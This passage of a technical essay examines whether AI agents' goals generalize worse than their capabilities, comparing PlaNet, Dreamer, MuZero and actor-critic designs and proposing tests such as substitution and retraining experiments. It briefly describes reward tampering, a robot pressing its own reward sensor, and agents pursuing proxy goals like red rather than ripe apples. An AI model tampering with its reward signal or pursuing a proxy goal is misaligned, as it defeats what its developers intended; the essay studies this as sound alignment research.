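| PlaNet | Encoder, transition model and reward model, jointly: reconstruct images, predict rewards, forecast the next state | A planner that uses the transition and reward models | The reward model |
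| Dreamer | The same, plus a value model that predicts imagined returns and an actor that raises them | The encoder and the actor | The reward model during training, the actor's own tendencies afterwards |
| MuZero | All parts, jointly: predict reward, value and the move that a search would choose | A tree search that uses all three predictions | The three predictions together |
| Actor-critic | Critic: predict return. Actor: take actions that raise it | The actor | An objective inferred from behaviour |

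**PlaNet** comes closest to the proposal, but its models are less independent than they look. Hafner and colleagues train them together, on one objective. Leaving out some detail, training tries to make this sum as large as possible at every step:

ln q(oₜ | sₜ) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ) − β · KL(state after seeing oₜ ‖ state predicted before seeing oₜ)

The first term is high when the agent can reconstruct the camera image oₜ from its compact state sₜ, and the second is high when it can predict the reward rₜ from that state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's estimate of the state, which uses the new image, to the transition model's forecast, which does not. β is the weight on this difference.

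In PlaNet, a bad reward prediction changes the encoder as well as the reward model during training. The transition model is trained to match the encoder's estimate of the state rather than the true state, and the encoder learns partly from rewards. Developers who train the transition model further to improve it will therefore usually change the reward model too, unless they freeze the other weights.

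**Dreamer** uses the same kind of world model (an encoder, transition model and reward model) but chooses actions with a trained actor instead of planning when it acts. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) trains the actor on imagined sequences that start from states the agent has actually visited. The transition model predicts where each action leads, the reward model scores the predicted states, and a value model estimates the rewards beyond the end of the sequence. Because all these parts are neural networks, the training procedure can calculate how a small change in an action would change the estimated value, and it adjusts the actor accordingly. The world model stays fixed during this step.

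After 5 million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points over 20 control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. Once training is over, the Dreamer agent only encodes its observations and runs the actor. It tracks the current state using some of the same components as the transition model, but it doesn't predict future states or use the reward model. Giving a trained agent a perfect reward model would therefore not change its behavior until someone retrained the actor.

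Dreamer's goal can therefore mean either what the reward model scores highly or what the actor tends to bring about. The "reward-result gap" is Leike and colleagues' term for the difference between a reward model and the reward function that a policy *seems* to be optimizing. It can come from too little exploration, training that stops too early, or a shift in the states that the agent meets. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* makes a similar distinction and points out that the two differ in an agent whose training has ended, since from then on it only optimizes its actions.

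**MuZero** has a transition model that makes no attempt to describe the world. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it to predict the immediate reward, the value, and the policy that a search would recommend. Its loss, summed over the current position and five imagined steps, is

loss in reward + loss in value + loss in policy + a small penalty on large weights

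No term in the loss requires the agent's internal state to match the true state, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. One network component outputs both the next internal state and the reward.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. But a researcher measuring the error in its transition model has no true state to compare its internal states with. Training could also discard the information that separates the intended goal from the proxy. If an apple robot of this type trains where red apples are the ripe ones, an internal state that tracks colour and ignores ripeness predicts every reward correctly. Attaching a perfect reward model afterwards wouldn't help, because the internal state would contain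 no information about ripeness. PlaNet is less exposed to this problem because it has to reconstruct the whole image, though it too will miss anything the camera doesn't capture.

MuZero's goal is also hard to locate. Its search combines the predicted rewards with the value function and the policy network. In Atari games it still played well with its search limited to a single simulation, so that it chose moves straight from the policy network. Correcting only the reward prediction would presumably change little in such an agent.

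The last design is the ordinary **actor-critic agent**, such as those Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Neither the actor nor the critic predicts the next state or the immediate reward. The critic doesn't stand for the goal, because it serves only to train the actor, and a trained actor can go against what its critic rates highly. The only remaining candidate is the goal one infers from the agent's behaviour.

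Such an actor may still contain something like a transition model. Ngo and colleagues cite a study by Freeman and colleagues in which agents learned to drive in a simple car-racing environment through model-free training alone, and learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product. But a researcher would have to find such a model before measuring its accuracy, and would also have to find whatever scores its predictions.

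### Knowing what earns reward and wanting it

Even when an agent has an explicit reward model, a prediction of reward is not obviously a goal, since an employee can know exactly how a company calculates bonuses without caring about the bonus. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually classify such a prediction as knowledge. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the classical model of an environment as a transition model plus a reward model, so reward belongs to the environment, as friction does. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the same definition and contrasts it with economists' use of "model", which covers the preferences and beliefs of the people whose choices the model describes.

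*Reward is not the optimization target*, by Alex Turner (2022), is the best-known statement of this doubt. Turner, who appears as TurnTrout in the discussion under Kumar's post, counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, the agent must prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Because he thinks reward reshapes the network, he doesn't generally expect deep reinforcement learning to produce such agents.

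Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient training, which includes PPO, so it applies directly to the actor-critic agents and only indirectly to planners. Some people think he should narrow the claim further. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The line between model-free and model-based agents may also not be sharp enough for Turner's purpose, since model-free training might produce a network that has learned to plan.

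For a planner like PlaNet, Turner's doubt has a good reply. The component whose predicted rewards decide between plans does the job of a goal, whatever we call it, because it determines which outcomes the agent steers towards. Swapping in a reward model that favours a fallen pole would make the agent drop the pole. Corrupting the transition model would also change the agent's behaviour, but the agent would then tend to miss the outcomes it scores highly. In an agent we can edit, it therefore seems reasonable to count a component as a goal rather than a belief if changing it makes the agent competently pursue something else. By this standard, Dreamer's reward model acts as a goal while the actor is being trained, but only as knowledge afterwards.

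A planner steers towards what its reward model scores highly, which may differ from the reward signal itself. Suppose a sensor in the crate triggers the apple robot's reward, and in training it fires exactly when a ripe apple lands. One reward model might learn to score ripe apples in the crate, and another to score the firing of the sensor. Both fit the training data. If the robot later finds that it can press the sensor with its gripper, the second model will correctly predict that pressing brings reward, so a robot using it will press the sensor. The first model will wrongly predict that pressing brings no reward, so a robot using that model will go on picking apples.

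So the more accurate model of the reward signal would produce the worse-behaved robot. Leike and colleagues call this kind of interference "reward tampering", and Ngo and colleagues expect some agents to learn goals tied to the feedback mechanism in this way. To test the thesis, researchers should therefore compare the reward model with the intended objective. Comparing it with the signal is good enough only where the agent cannot interfere with the signal.

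### A value function contains beliefs as well as goals

A value function forecasts reward, so it depends on what earns reward, where actions lead, and what the agent will do next. This makes it a poor stand-in for the goal, even in the many agents that have a value function but no reward model.

Suppose 8 ripe apples, each worth a reward of 1, hang on the far side of a sound bridge. Ignoring discounting, the value of being at the bridge is 8 for a robot that will cross and pick them all. One robot estimates the value at 4 because it believes the bridge has an even chance of being closed. A second estimates 4 because it counts only half of the apples as worth picking. A third is right about the bridge and the apples, but its clumsy policy will drop half the fruit, so its estimate of 4 is correct. We can't tell which robot we have from the estimate alone. We can split a value error exactly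 into a transition part and a reward part, but only if we know the true transitions and rewards.

Reward functions can have the same problem, though to a lesser degree. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the reward functions people write or teach often mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it, and that people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the result. A grower who gives the robot a small reward for standing next to a laden tree has built in the belief that standing there leads to picking. A reward model can learn that reward perfectly and still mislead the robot in an orchard where the laden trees are diseased.

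### Perception and search are competences too

The proposal also leaves out two parts of the agent. One is PlaNet's planner, which learns nothing but limits what the agent can do. Even with the true simulator, it scored 160 points less on the finger-spinning task than D4PG, a model-free agent that scored 985 after learning from images over 100,000 episodes. The planner's predictions were perfect, so the shortfall must come from the search, perhaps because it looks only 12 actions ahead. Hafner and colleagues also found that, on every task, refining the candidate plans over several rounds beat taking the best of 1,000 random ones. An agent can therefore fail in a new environment that calls for longer or more precise plans, even with both of its models intact.

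The encoder is a deeper problem because the transition model and the reward model both depend on it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on a coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" when it is elsewhere. If so, the failure begins in perception, even though it looks like a change of goal. In a planner, the encoder might represent a red, unripe apple as ripe. The reward model would then give the apple the high score appropriate for a ripe one, and the transition model would predict a crate of ripe apples, matching the encoder's later output. The robot would pick the wrong fruit even though both models were consistent with the encoder.

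A version of PlaNet that learned six tasks at once shows how much a reward model can depend on perception. Hafner and colleagues didn't tell the agent which task it was facing, so it had to infer this from the images. The same reward model had to predict high reward for a raised pole in one scene and a running body in another. If the agent mistook one scene for another, it would skilfully pursue the wrong objective.

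### When the mapping is good enough to test

The proposal can still be useful, but only in experiments where the agent chooses its actions by searching over predicted outcomes and scoring them with the reward model as it acts. PlaNet does this. Dreamer would too if researchers replaced its actor with a planner run on its trained world model, but they would then be testing a different agent from the one that Dreamer's training produced.

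Researchers must also be able to compare the transition model's predictions with something real. In PlaNet, they can turn a predicted state back into an image, or compare it with the state the encoder later infers from the actual observations. The second comparison is only as reliable as the encoder is in the new environment. MuZero does not meet this condition, and for agents like it, researchers can compare only the predicted rewards, values and moves with the real ones.

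Researchers can check whether the encoder caused the failure by freezing it and training a new reward model on its states, using correctly labelled examples from the new environment. If the new model can distinguish ripe apples from red ones, the encoder's states contained the information and the old reward model misused it. If it can't, the failure is in perception and shouldn't be called a wrong goal. The training examples should be different from the ones used for scoring, or the new model could succeed by memorizing them.

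The planner also needs to be tested with the true transitions and true rewards in the changed environment. If it does poorly, some of the lost return is due to the search, and repairing the transition or reward model won't recover that part. Where rewards lie beyond the planning horizon, the agent also needs a value function, whose errors have to be measured separately because they mix beliefs with goals.

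An experiment that meets these conditions can show that a failure is in the reward model, but it can't always show what kind of failure it is. To tell a robot that wants red apples from one that wants ripe apples but misjudges frozen fruit, researchers would have to vary redness and softness independently and check which one changes the scores.

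## Putting transition, reward and value errors on one scale

Suppose the apple robot's transition model misplaces the robot by 3 centimetres on average, and its reward model misjudges the reward for a picked apple by 0.2. We can't tell from these figures which model is worse, because centimetres and rewards are different units. Converting the first error to 0.03 metres would make it the smaller number, though the robot hasn't changed. If a researcher measures PlaNet's prediction errors in pixels, a slight error in the sky can outweigh an error in the patch of skin that distinguishes a ripe apple, because the sky covers thousands of pixels and the patch may cover only ten.

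Dividing each model's error in the new environment by its own training error would remove the units, but the ratio would depend heavily on how small the training error was. It also wouldn't show whether the errors affect what the agent does, and they may not. In a navigation task in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), three world models whose prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two planned about equally well.

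### Different rewards, same choices

Two reward functions can also give different numbers almost everywhere and still lead to the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call reward functions R and R′ equivalent if

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive number λ and some function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to every state. The factor λ only changes the scale. The other two terms, known as potential shaping, pay the agent for entering a state with high potential and charge it for leaving.

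For example, the grower might set the potential at 3 beside a tree full of fruit and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains 3 when it reaches the tree and loses 3 when it leaves, so it gains nothing overall by visiting trees without picking anything. With discounting, the shaping terms over an endless run sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the robot does next. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. A reward model that learned the shaped reward would therefore do no harm, even though it would be wrong by 3 at every arrival and departure.

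That is strictly true only of an agent that plans without a time limit. If a planner looked 12 steps ahead and had no value function, each candidate plan's score would include a leftover γ¹²Φ(s₁₂), so the planner would favour plans that end beside a tree.

Small differences between reward functions can also be disastrous. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that if we multiply a reward function by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number, the two results are almost identical by squared difference but rank policies in opposite orders.

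Gleave and colleagues designed the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore the harmless differences. Its first step corrects each reward function for shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the change cancels. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

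The distance can reveal errors that don't show in an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent should prefer state A to B and B to C, but has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A either way, so the mistake appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent heads for C instead of B. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that have the same best route when every move succeeds. The distance between the functions was 0.27, because the best routes differ once the agent can slip off a cliff.

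However, the result depends on which transitions the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. On an expert's trajectories, the estimated distance from Mirage to the true reward was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself. On a mixture of expert and random trajectories, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

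Many of the randomly sampled transitions could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates learned reward models outside their training distribution, where their outputs are inaccurate.

Skalse and colleagues use the true transitions to compare reward functions. They show that in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. For instance, a reward of 1 for every attempt to grip an apple is equivalent to a reward of 2 for every successful grip if half of all attempts succeed. If rain makes the fruit slippery and only a quarter succeed, the two are no longer equivalent. So whether a reward model is accurate enough depends partly on the transitions,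 and a distance between reward functions can't fully isolate the reward model's error. It also doesn't measure the transition model's error. To compare the two errors, we need to express both in units of return.

### The value-error identity

Fix a policy, and let V be its true value function. Let V̂ be the value function that the same policy would have if the agent's learned models were correct. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

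V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂

V = r + γPV

P̂V̂ stands for the average of V̂ over the next states that the transition model predicts, and PV for the average of V over the next states that really occur. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂V̂ − PV)

The last bracket mixes two differences, because both the transitions and the value functions differ. Adding and subtracting γPV̂ separates them:

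V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂V̂ − PV̂) + γP(V̂ − V)

The final term is the quantity we started with, one true step later and discounted once. We can therefore replace it by the whole right-hand side, evaluated at the next state, and repeat. The leftover term shrinks towards zero because γ is below 1, and what remains is the sum

V̂(s₀) − V(s₀) = E Σₜ γᵗ [ (r̂ₜ − rₜ) + γ(P̂V̂ − PV̂)ₜ ]

where the average E is over *true* trajectories that follow the policy from s₀. The model's value minus the true value is the discounted sum of the reward errors plus γ times the transition errors, with each transition error weighted by the model's value function.

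*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) proves this identity with the opposite sign and describes it as standard. The paper calls the expression in square brackets the residual, and describes it as "decision-aware" because a transition error counts only to the extent that it changes the predicted value of what comes next. An error of 10 centimetres in the apple robot's position adds nothing on open ground, where every spot nearby has the same value, but may add a lot at the edge of a ditch.

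The two errors now share a unit, but they aren't independent, because the weights come from V̂, which the agent computes with its own reward model. If that model assigns no reward to ripe apples, a false belief that the robot can't reach them adds nothing to the sum. If the reward model is corrected, the same false belief does add to the sum.

A large value error doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice, either. If the model undervalues every policy by 5, the agent still picks the best one. Ariq and Ahmad therefore subtract the identity for one policy from the identity for another, so the error in comparing the two depends only on the difference between their sums of residuals. They used a learned world model to rank 45 policies in each of two simulated movement tasks, and the rankings agreed well with the true ones (Kendall's τ was 0.96 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

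*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar separation for individual plans. It split each world model's prediction error into a part common to all candidate plans from the same start and a part that varied between plans. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the varying part still did more to put the plans in the right order.

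### What a trained critic adds

V̂ is the exact value function that the learned models imply, whereas a trained critic, which we can write V_φ, is only an approximation. The critic's error has two parts:

V_φ − V = (V_φ − V̂) + (V̂ − V)

The identity covers the second part. The first is the critic's own fitting error, which can be large even if both models are perfect.

In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) used training data covering every single-wall maze on a three-by-three grid, then tested the agent on mazes with two walls. They trained a value function on sequences generated by a learned model. When the data also included transitions from just one cell of each test maze, ten-step generated sequences starting there were enough for the agent to choose correctly throughout the maze in most of 30 runs. With no data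 from the test mazes, it failed. Young and colleagues suggest that planning with the model at test time would have helped in that case. If so, the model generalized to mazes where the value function did not, and a researcher who looked only at the value function would have blamed the wrong component.

A model-free agent has no V̂, so a researcher can measure the critic's total error but can't divide it this way.

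### A corridor with two things wrong

A small example shows what the identity does not determine. An agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10. At each step it can walk or jump one cell to the left or right. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or cell 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

In training, a coin worth 1 lay in cell 10 and the path was clear. At test, the coin is in cell 2 and entering cell 10 gives a reward of −1. Cell 7 now holds a block that the agent can get onto only by jumping; if it tries to walk there from cell 6, it stays in cell 6. The agent's weights are frozen, so its reward model still assigns 1 to cell 10 and 0 to every other cell, and its transition model still predicts that the agent can walk past cell 7. At every step, the planner finds the best plan according to these models, choosing walking over jumping when the scores are equal.

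The agent plans to walk right and expects its fifth step to earn the coin, so it estimates the plan's value as 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. In fact, it reaches cell 6 and keeps trying to walk into the block, so the true value of always walking right is 0.

To apply the identity, we follow the true path. The first step, from 5 to 6, goes as predicted. At every later step the model predicts cell 7, which has a model value of 0.9² = 0.81, but the agent remains in cell 6, which has a model value of 0.9³ = 0.729. Each failed attempt therefore adds a transition term of 0.9 × (0.81 − 0.729) = 0.0729, discounted by when it happens:

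0.0729 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.0729 × 9 ≈ 0.656

This accounts for the whole value error. The reward terms are all zero because the agent never enters a cell that its reward model gets wrong. On this accounting, the transition model causes all of the error, even though correcting the model would let the agent reach cell 10, where it loses a point.

How the error divides between the reward and transition models also depends on how we do the algebra. If we add and subtract γP̂V instead of γPV̂, we get an equally exact identity that follows the *imagined* path and weights transition errors by the *true* value function. On the imagined path the agent reaches cell 10 and expects 1 where it should expect −1, so the reward term is 0.9⁴ × 2 ≈ 1.312. The transition term comes from the imagined step into cell 7. Continuing from cell 7 would really lead to the penalty, so its true value is −0.81,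 whereas the true value of cell 6 is 0. The transition term is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × (−0.81 − 0) ≈ −0.656. The total is still 0.656, but now the reward term is twice the total error and the transition term cancels half of the reward term.

Both versions correctly give the size of the value error for a fixed policy, but we can't use either to predict what the agent would do if someone corrected one of its models, because the agent would then choose a different policy.

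### Replacing one component at a time

A researcher can answer that question directly with the *substitution test*, which involves replacing one learned component with the true one, letting the agent plan again, and measuring how much of the lost return it recovers. Two components give four versions of the agent, all run with the same planner and starting states. In the corridor, they behave as follows.

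| Transition model | Reward model | What the agent does | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Walks right and gets stuck in cell 6 | 0 |
| True | Learned | Walks to 6, jumps onto 7, walks to 10 | −0.9⁴ ≈ −0.66 |
| Learned | True | Walks left to the coin in three steps | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| True | True | Walks left to the coin in three steps | 0.9² = 0.81 |

With only the true transitions, the planner correctly predicts that walking into cell 7 fails and that jumping works. The route to cell 10 still takes five steps and the planner still values it at 0.656, so the agent takes it and receives −1 on the fifth step. With only the true reward, the planner correctly locates the coin in cell 2, so the agent heads left. The planner's predictions about cell 7 are still wrong, but the agent never goes there.

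The original agent loses 0.81 compared with the fully corrected one. Supplying the true reward recovers all of this loss, but supplying the true transitions makes it 81% larger. Ngo and colleagues warned that a better planner guided by a biased reward model could cause this harm.

The effects of the two corrections are not additive. Correcting only the transition model changes the return by −0.66 and correcting only the reward model changes it by +0.81, which sum to 0.15, but correcting both raises it by 0.81. The 0.66 difference is an *interaction*. Correcting the transition model lowers the return by 0.66 if the reward model is wrong and has no effect if the reward model is right. The change attributed to each correction therefore depends on the order. If we correct the transitions first, correcting the reward then appears to add 1.47. If we correct the reward first, that adds 0.81 and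 correcting the transitions adds nothing. Reporting only one order can mislead, so researchers should publish all four returns (with neither correction, with each alone, and with both).

The transition model can also matter. Suppose the block is in cell 4 instead, between the agent and the coin, and the agent still believes that walking works everywhere. The original agent walks right unobstructed and gets −0.66, and correcting only its transitions changes nothing. Correcting only its reward model sends it left, where it gets stuck against the block and earns 0. It reaches the coin, for 0.81, only if both models are right. The models contain the same number of mistakes as before, one blocked cell and two wrong rewards, but the test results differ because the block is now on the route to the coin. A researcher would need to try many layouts before drawing general conclusions about either model.

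In real agents, the planner can also cause some of the loss. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned transition model with the true simulator and left the rest of the agent unchanged, including its search budget. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube-pushing task, but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on a task of moving between two rooms. In 86 of the 87 failures on the second task, none of the candidate plans the search produced at either logged planning step reached the goal. They did not test a distribution shift or replace a reward model, so their experiment covers only part of the table above.

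A run with "true transitions" still includes the encoder's errors, because the encoder must convert the simulator's true next state into the agent's own format before a learned reward model can use it.

A value function is even harder to replace, because inserting the true one would also correct the agent's reward and transition errors. Replacing V_φ with V̂, the value computed exactly from the agent's learned models, measures the critic's fitting error alone.

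### What a fair comparison must equalize

A substitution test shows which model's errors reduce return more in a particular environment, but it can't show which model *generalizes* better unless both had a similar chance to learn. Both need informative training signals about equally often. On the direct route through the training corridor, every step gives the transition model information about a move, but only one step in five brings any reward. Young and colleagues added occasional random jumps to rewarding states, so that even an agent that behaved badly could learn what earned reward. The two models' training data should also cover the same states. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a transition model on data from one policy and found that its error grew as they tested it on policies that behaved more and more differently, though it grew more slowly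 when they had trained on more data. A reward model trained on rewards from only a few places may therefore do worse than a transition model trained everywhere simply because the test states are further from its training data. Researchers should train both models on the same transitions, with enough rewarded and unrewarded examples for each kind of state, and then test them on states equally far from each model's training data.

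## What the thesis predicts, and what would count against it

Once a researcher can measure both models' errors in units of return, an experiment could check the thesis's predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss agents with separate transition and reward models, so the five predictions below are inferences from their premises, and either author might reject some of these predictions. All five concern a planner like PlaNet, which uses its reward model to choose between plans as it acts.

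Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust capabilities, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not in the test. They think almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, though meeting them doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. The apple robot meets both if it was trained in many orchards where the red apples were the ripe ones and is then put in one where some red apples are unripe.

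### The reward model should cost more as the shift grows

If the environment corrects false beliefs and nothing comparable corrects goals, a transition model should stay accurate further from its training data than a reward model does. To check this, a researcher can run the substitution test at several sizes of shift. Write J(P̂, r̂) for the return with both learned models, and remove a hat wherever the true component replaces the learned one. Then

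reward gain = J(P̂, r) − J(P̂, r̂)

transition gain = J(P, r̂) − J(P̂, r̂)

If the thesis is right, the reward gain should be larger than the transition gain, and the difference should grow as the shift grows. Someone who agrees with Millidge should expect the transition gain to be larger, because the robot would still recognize a ripe apple in orchards where it can no longer drive.

Yudkowsky's item 21 has a condition that complicates the comparison, which is that capabilities have started to generalize far. A planner meets that condition if it would still do well when given the true reward, which means that J(P̂, r) is close to J(P, r). But then the reward gain can't be much smaller than the transition gain. Suppose a fully corrected robot would pick 100 ripe apples a day in the new orchard, and a robot with the true reward and its own transition model would pick 95. Correcting only the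 transition model can't take the robot above 100, so the transition gain can exceed the reward gain by at most 5 apples, whatever the reward model.

For a competent agent, then, the useful measurement is the return it gets using both of its own models. If the robot picks 20 ripe apples, most of its competence has been wasted because of its reward model, which supports the thesis. Picking 94, even in orchards full of red, unripe fruit, would count against the thesis.

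Suppose that the robot would pick only 10 apples even with the true reward, because its wheels slip. Item 21 doesn't apply to this robot, so the result is neutral. But Item 22 requires only that capabilities generalize "at all", and a transition gain that is consistently the larger one counts against Item 22.

A researcher could also determine the result by choosing which shift to test. For example, repainting the apples harms only the reward model, while icing the ground harms mainly the transition model. It would be fairer to list the possible changes before training (slope, weather, lighting, apple variety), apply them at random, and measure the size of a shift by how rarely similar situations occurred in training.

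### Retrained agents should agree about transitions and disagree about reward

If there is one true answer about the environment but the goal is a free parameter, then retraining with a different random seed should produce much the same transition model but a different reward model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use a test of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. To detect this, they retrain several times, varying something arbitrary such as the seed, confirm that the resulting models score alike, and then compare them on a different kind of data.

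To apply the test here, the researcher could give all the retrained agents the same list of candidate plans in the new environment. Each agent ranks the plans once with its own transition model and the true reward, and once with the true transitions and its own reward model. Rankings put both kinds of disagreement on one scale, and they are unaffected by harmless differences such as a reward model that doubles every score. The thesis implies that the agents' rankings match closely when only their transition models differ and less closely when only their reward models differ, while the opposite thesis implies the reverse.

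However, the agents could all agree and still be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which every training run shows the same defect. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Similarly, every retrained robot might learn to want red apples, perhaps because redness is easier for a network to detect than ripeness. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' misdirected behaviour was consistent across seeds. Such a result would contradict the idea that chance decides the goal, but not Soares's claim, which is only that nothing pulls an AI's objective strongly towards what its developers want. The thesis would lose support if the agents agreed about reward and were right about it in orchards where redness misleads.

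### What competence pins down in theory

There is a mathematical argument for the part of the prediction that concerns transitions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "reach the gate, then pick an apple". The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

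√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability of the transition.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the grower wants to know how often the robot's grip succeeds. He gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have *at most* k of its next 100 grips succeed, or turn right and then have *more than* k succeed. A competent robot chooses whichever outcome is more likely, so it turns right when k is small and left when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, its grip must succeed about 70% of the time. The grower can work out this probability from the robot's behaviour, whether or not the robot has a component called a transition model.

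With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.07 for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the allowed error is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without having learned how likely rare events are, and a distribution shift may make those events common. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not have learned any transition probabilities.

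Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered transition probabilities that were accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. The original proof covers only agents that never act randomly and that observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, though the estimate is less accurate for agents that act randomly. It also shows that the result holds for agents competent at a much smaller set of goals.

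This fits Soares's picture quite well. Competence at many goals determines what the agent knows about the environment, and the goal remains an input that anyone can change. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. An observer can fully determine the reward only by seeing the agent's optimal behaviour in *several environments*, whereas determining the transitions requires seeing its behaviour under *several goals*. By analogy, giving a robot fifty jobs in one orchard might determine its transition model, and giving it one job in fifty varied orchards might do more to determine its reward model. The analogy is loose, because both results are about what an observer can infer from an agent, not what an agent learns from data. But it suggests that the kind of variety in training could determine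 which model the retrained agents agree about.

The theorem also leaves out distribution shift, since the goals change but the environment doesn't. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to the environment must have learned a causal model of which variables affect which. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment can't rely on familiar correlations between symptoms and diseases. She has to know how the treatment affects both the symptoms and the diseases.

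Training data often can't supply this knowledge. If two variables always change together, the data may fit either direction of causation equally well. An agent that guesses the wrong direction will predict perfectly until something intervenes on one of the variables. So Richens and Everitt show what a robust agent must know, but not that training will teach it. They also assume that the objective is known and unchanged, so they have no matching result about goals. Their proofs don't yet cover agents whose actions alter the environment.

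D'Amour and colleagues give an example of an underspecified transition model. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day that lasts 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 that lasts 2 days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. Models that started training from different guesses about D fitted the early data identically and then made very different forecasts. There was one true answer about this environment, but the training data didn't determine it.

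Language models provide some evidence on the reward side. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three network sizes, using five seeds for pretraining and five for the second stage of training. The standard deviation of their accuracies on held-out data was at most 1.2 percentage points. But when models with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Near-ties could explain some of that disagreement, but not why the models with other pretraining seeds also gave the chosen answers much lower scores.

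Eisenstein and colleagues found that these reward models sometimes disagreed but also shared some mistakes, such as giving a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. They didn't train transition models for comparison, so their results support only half of the prediction.

### Reward errors should amount to another goal

If the robot has learned a proxy, its reward model should overrate red, unripe apples and underrate ripe green ones in every orchard, so "pick red apples" should account for its scores better than "pick ripe apples" does. If the errors were noise, the robot might overrate a mossy stone in one orchard and a fence post in the next.

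The thesis has to predict that the agent will pursue a different goal that is simple and carries over to new cases. Predicting only a different goal is too weak, because a planner pursues whatever its reward model scores highly, and even a garbled reward model defines some goal. A researcher could use half of the test orchards to find a short description that fits the reward model's scores, such as a weighted sum of redness, size and softness, then test how well it predicts the scores in the other half. If the description predicts those scores better than the intended objective does, the result supports the thesis.

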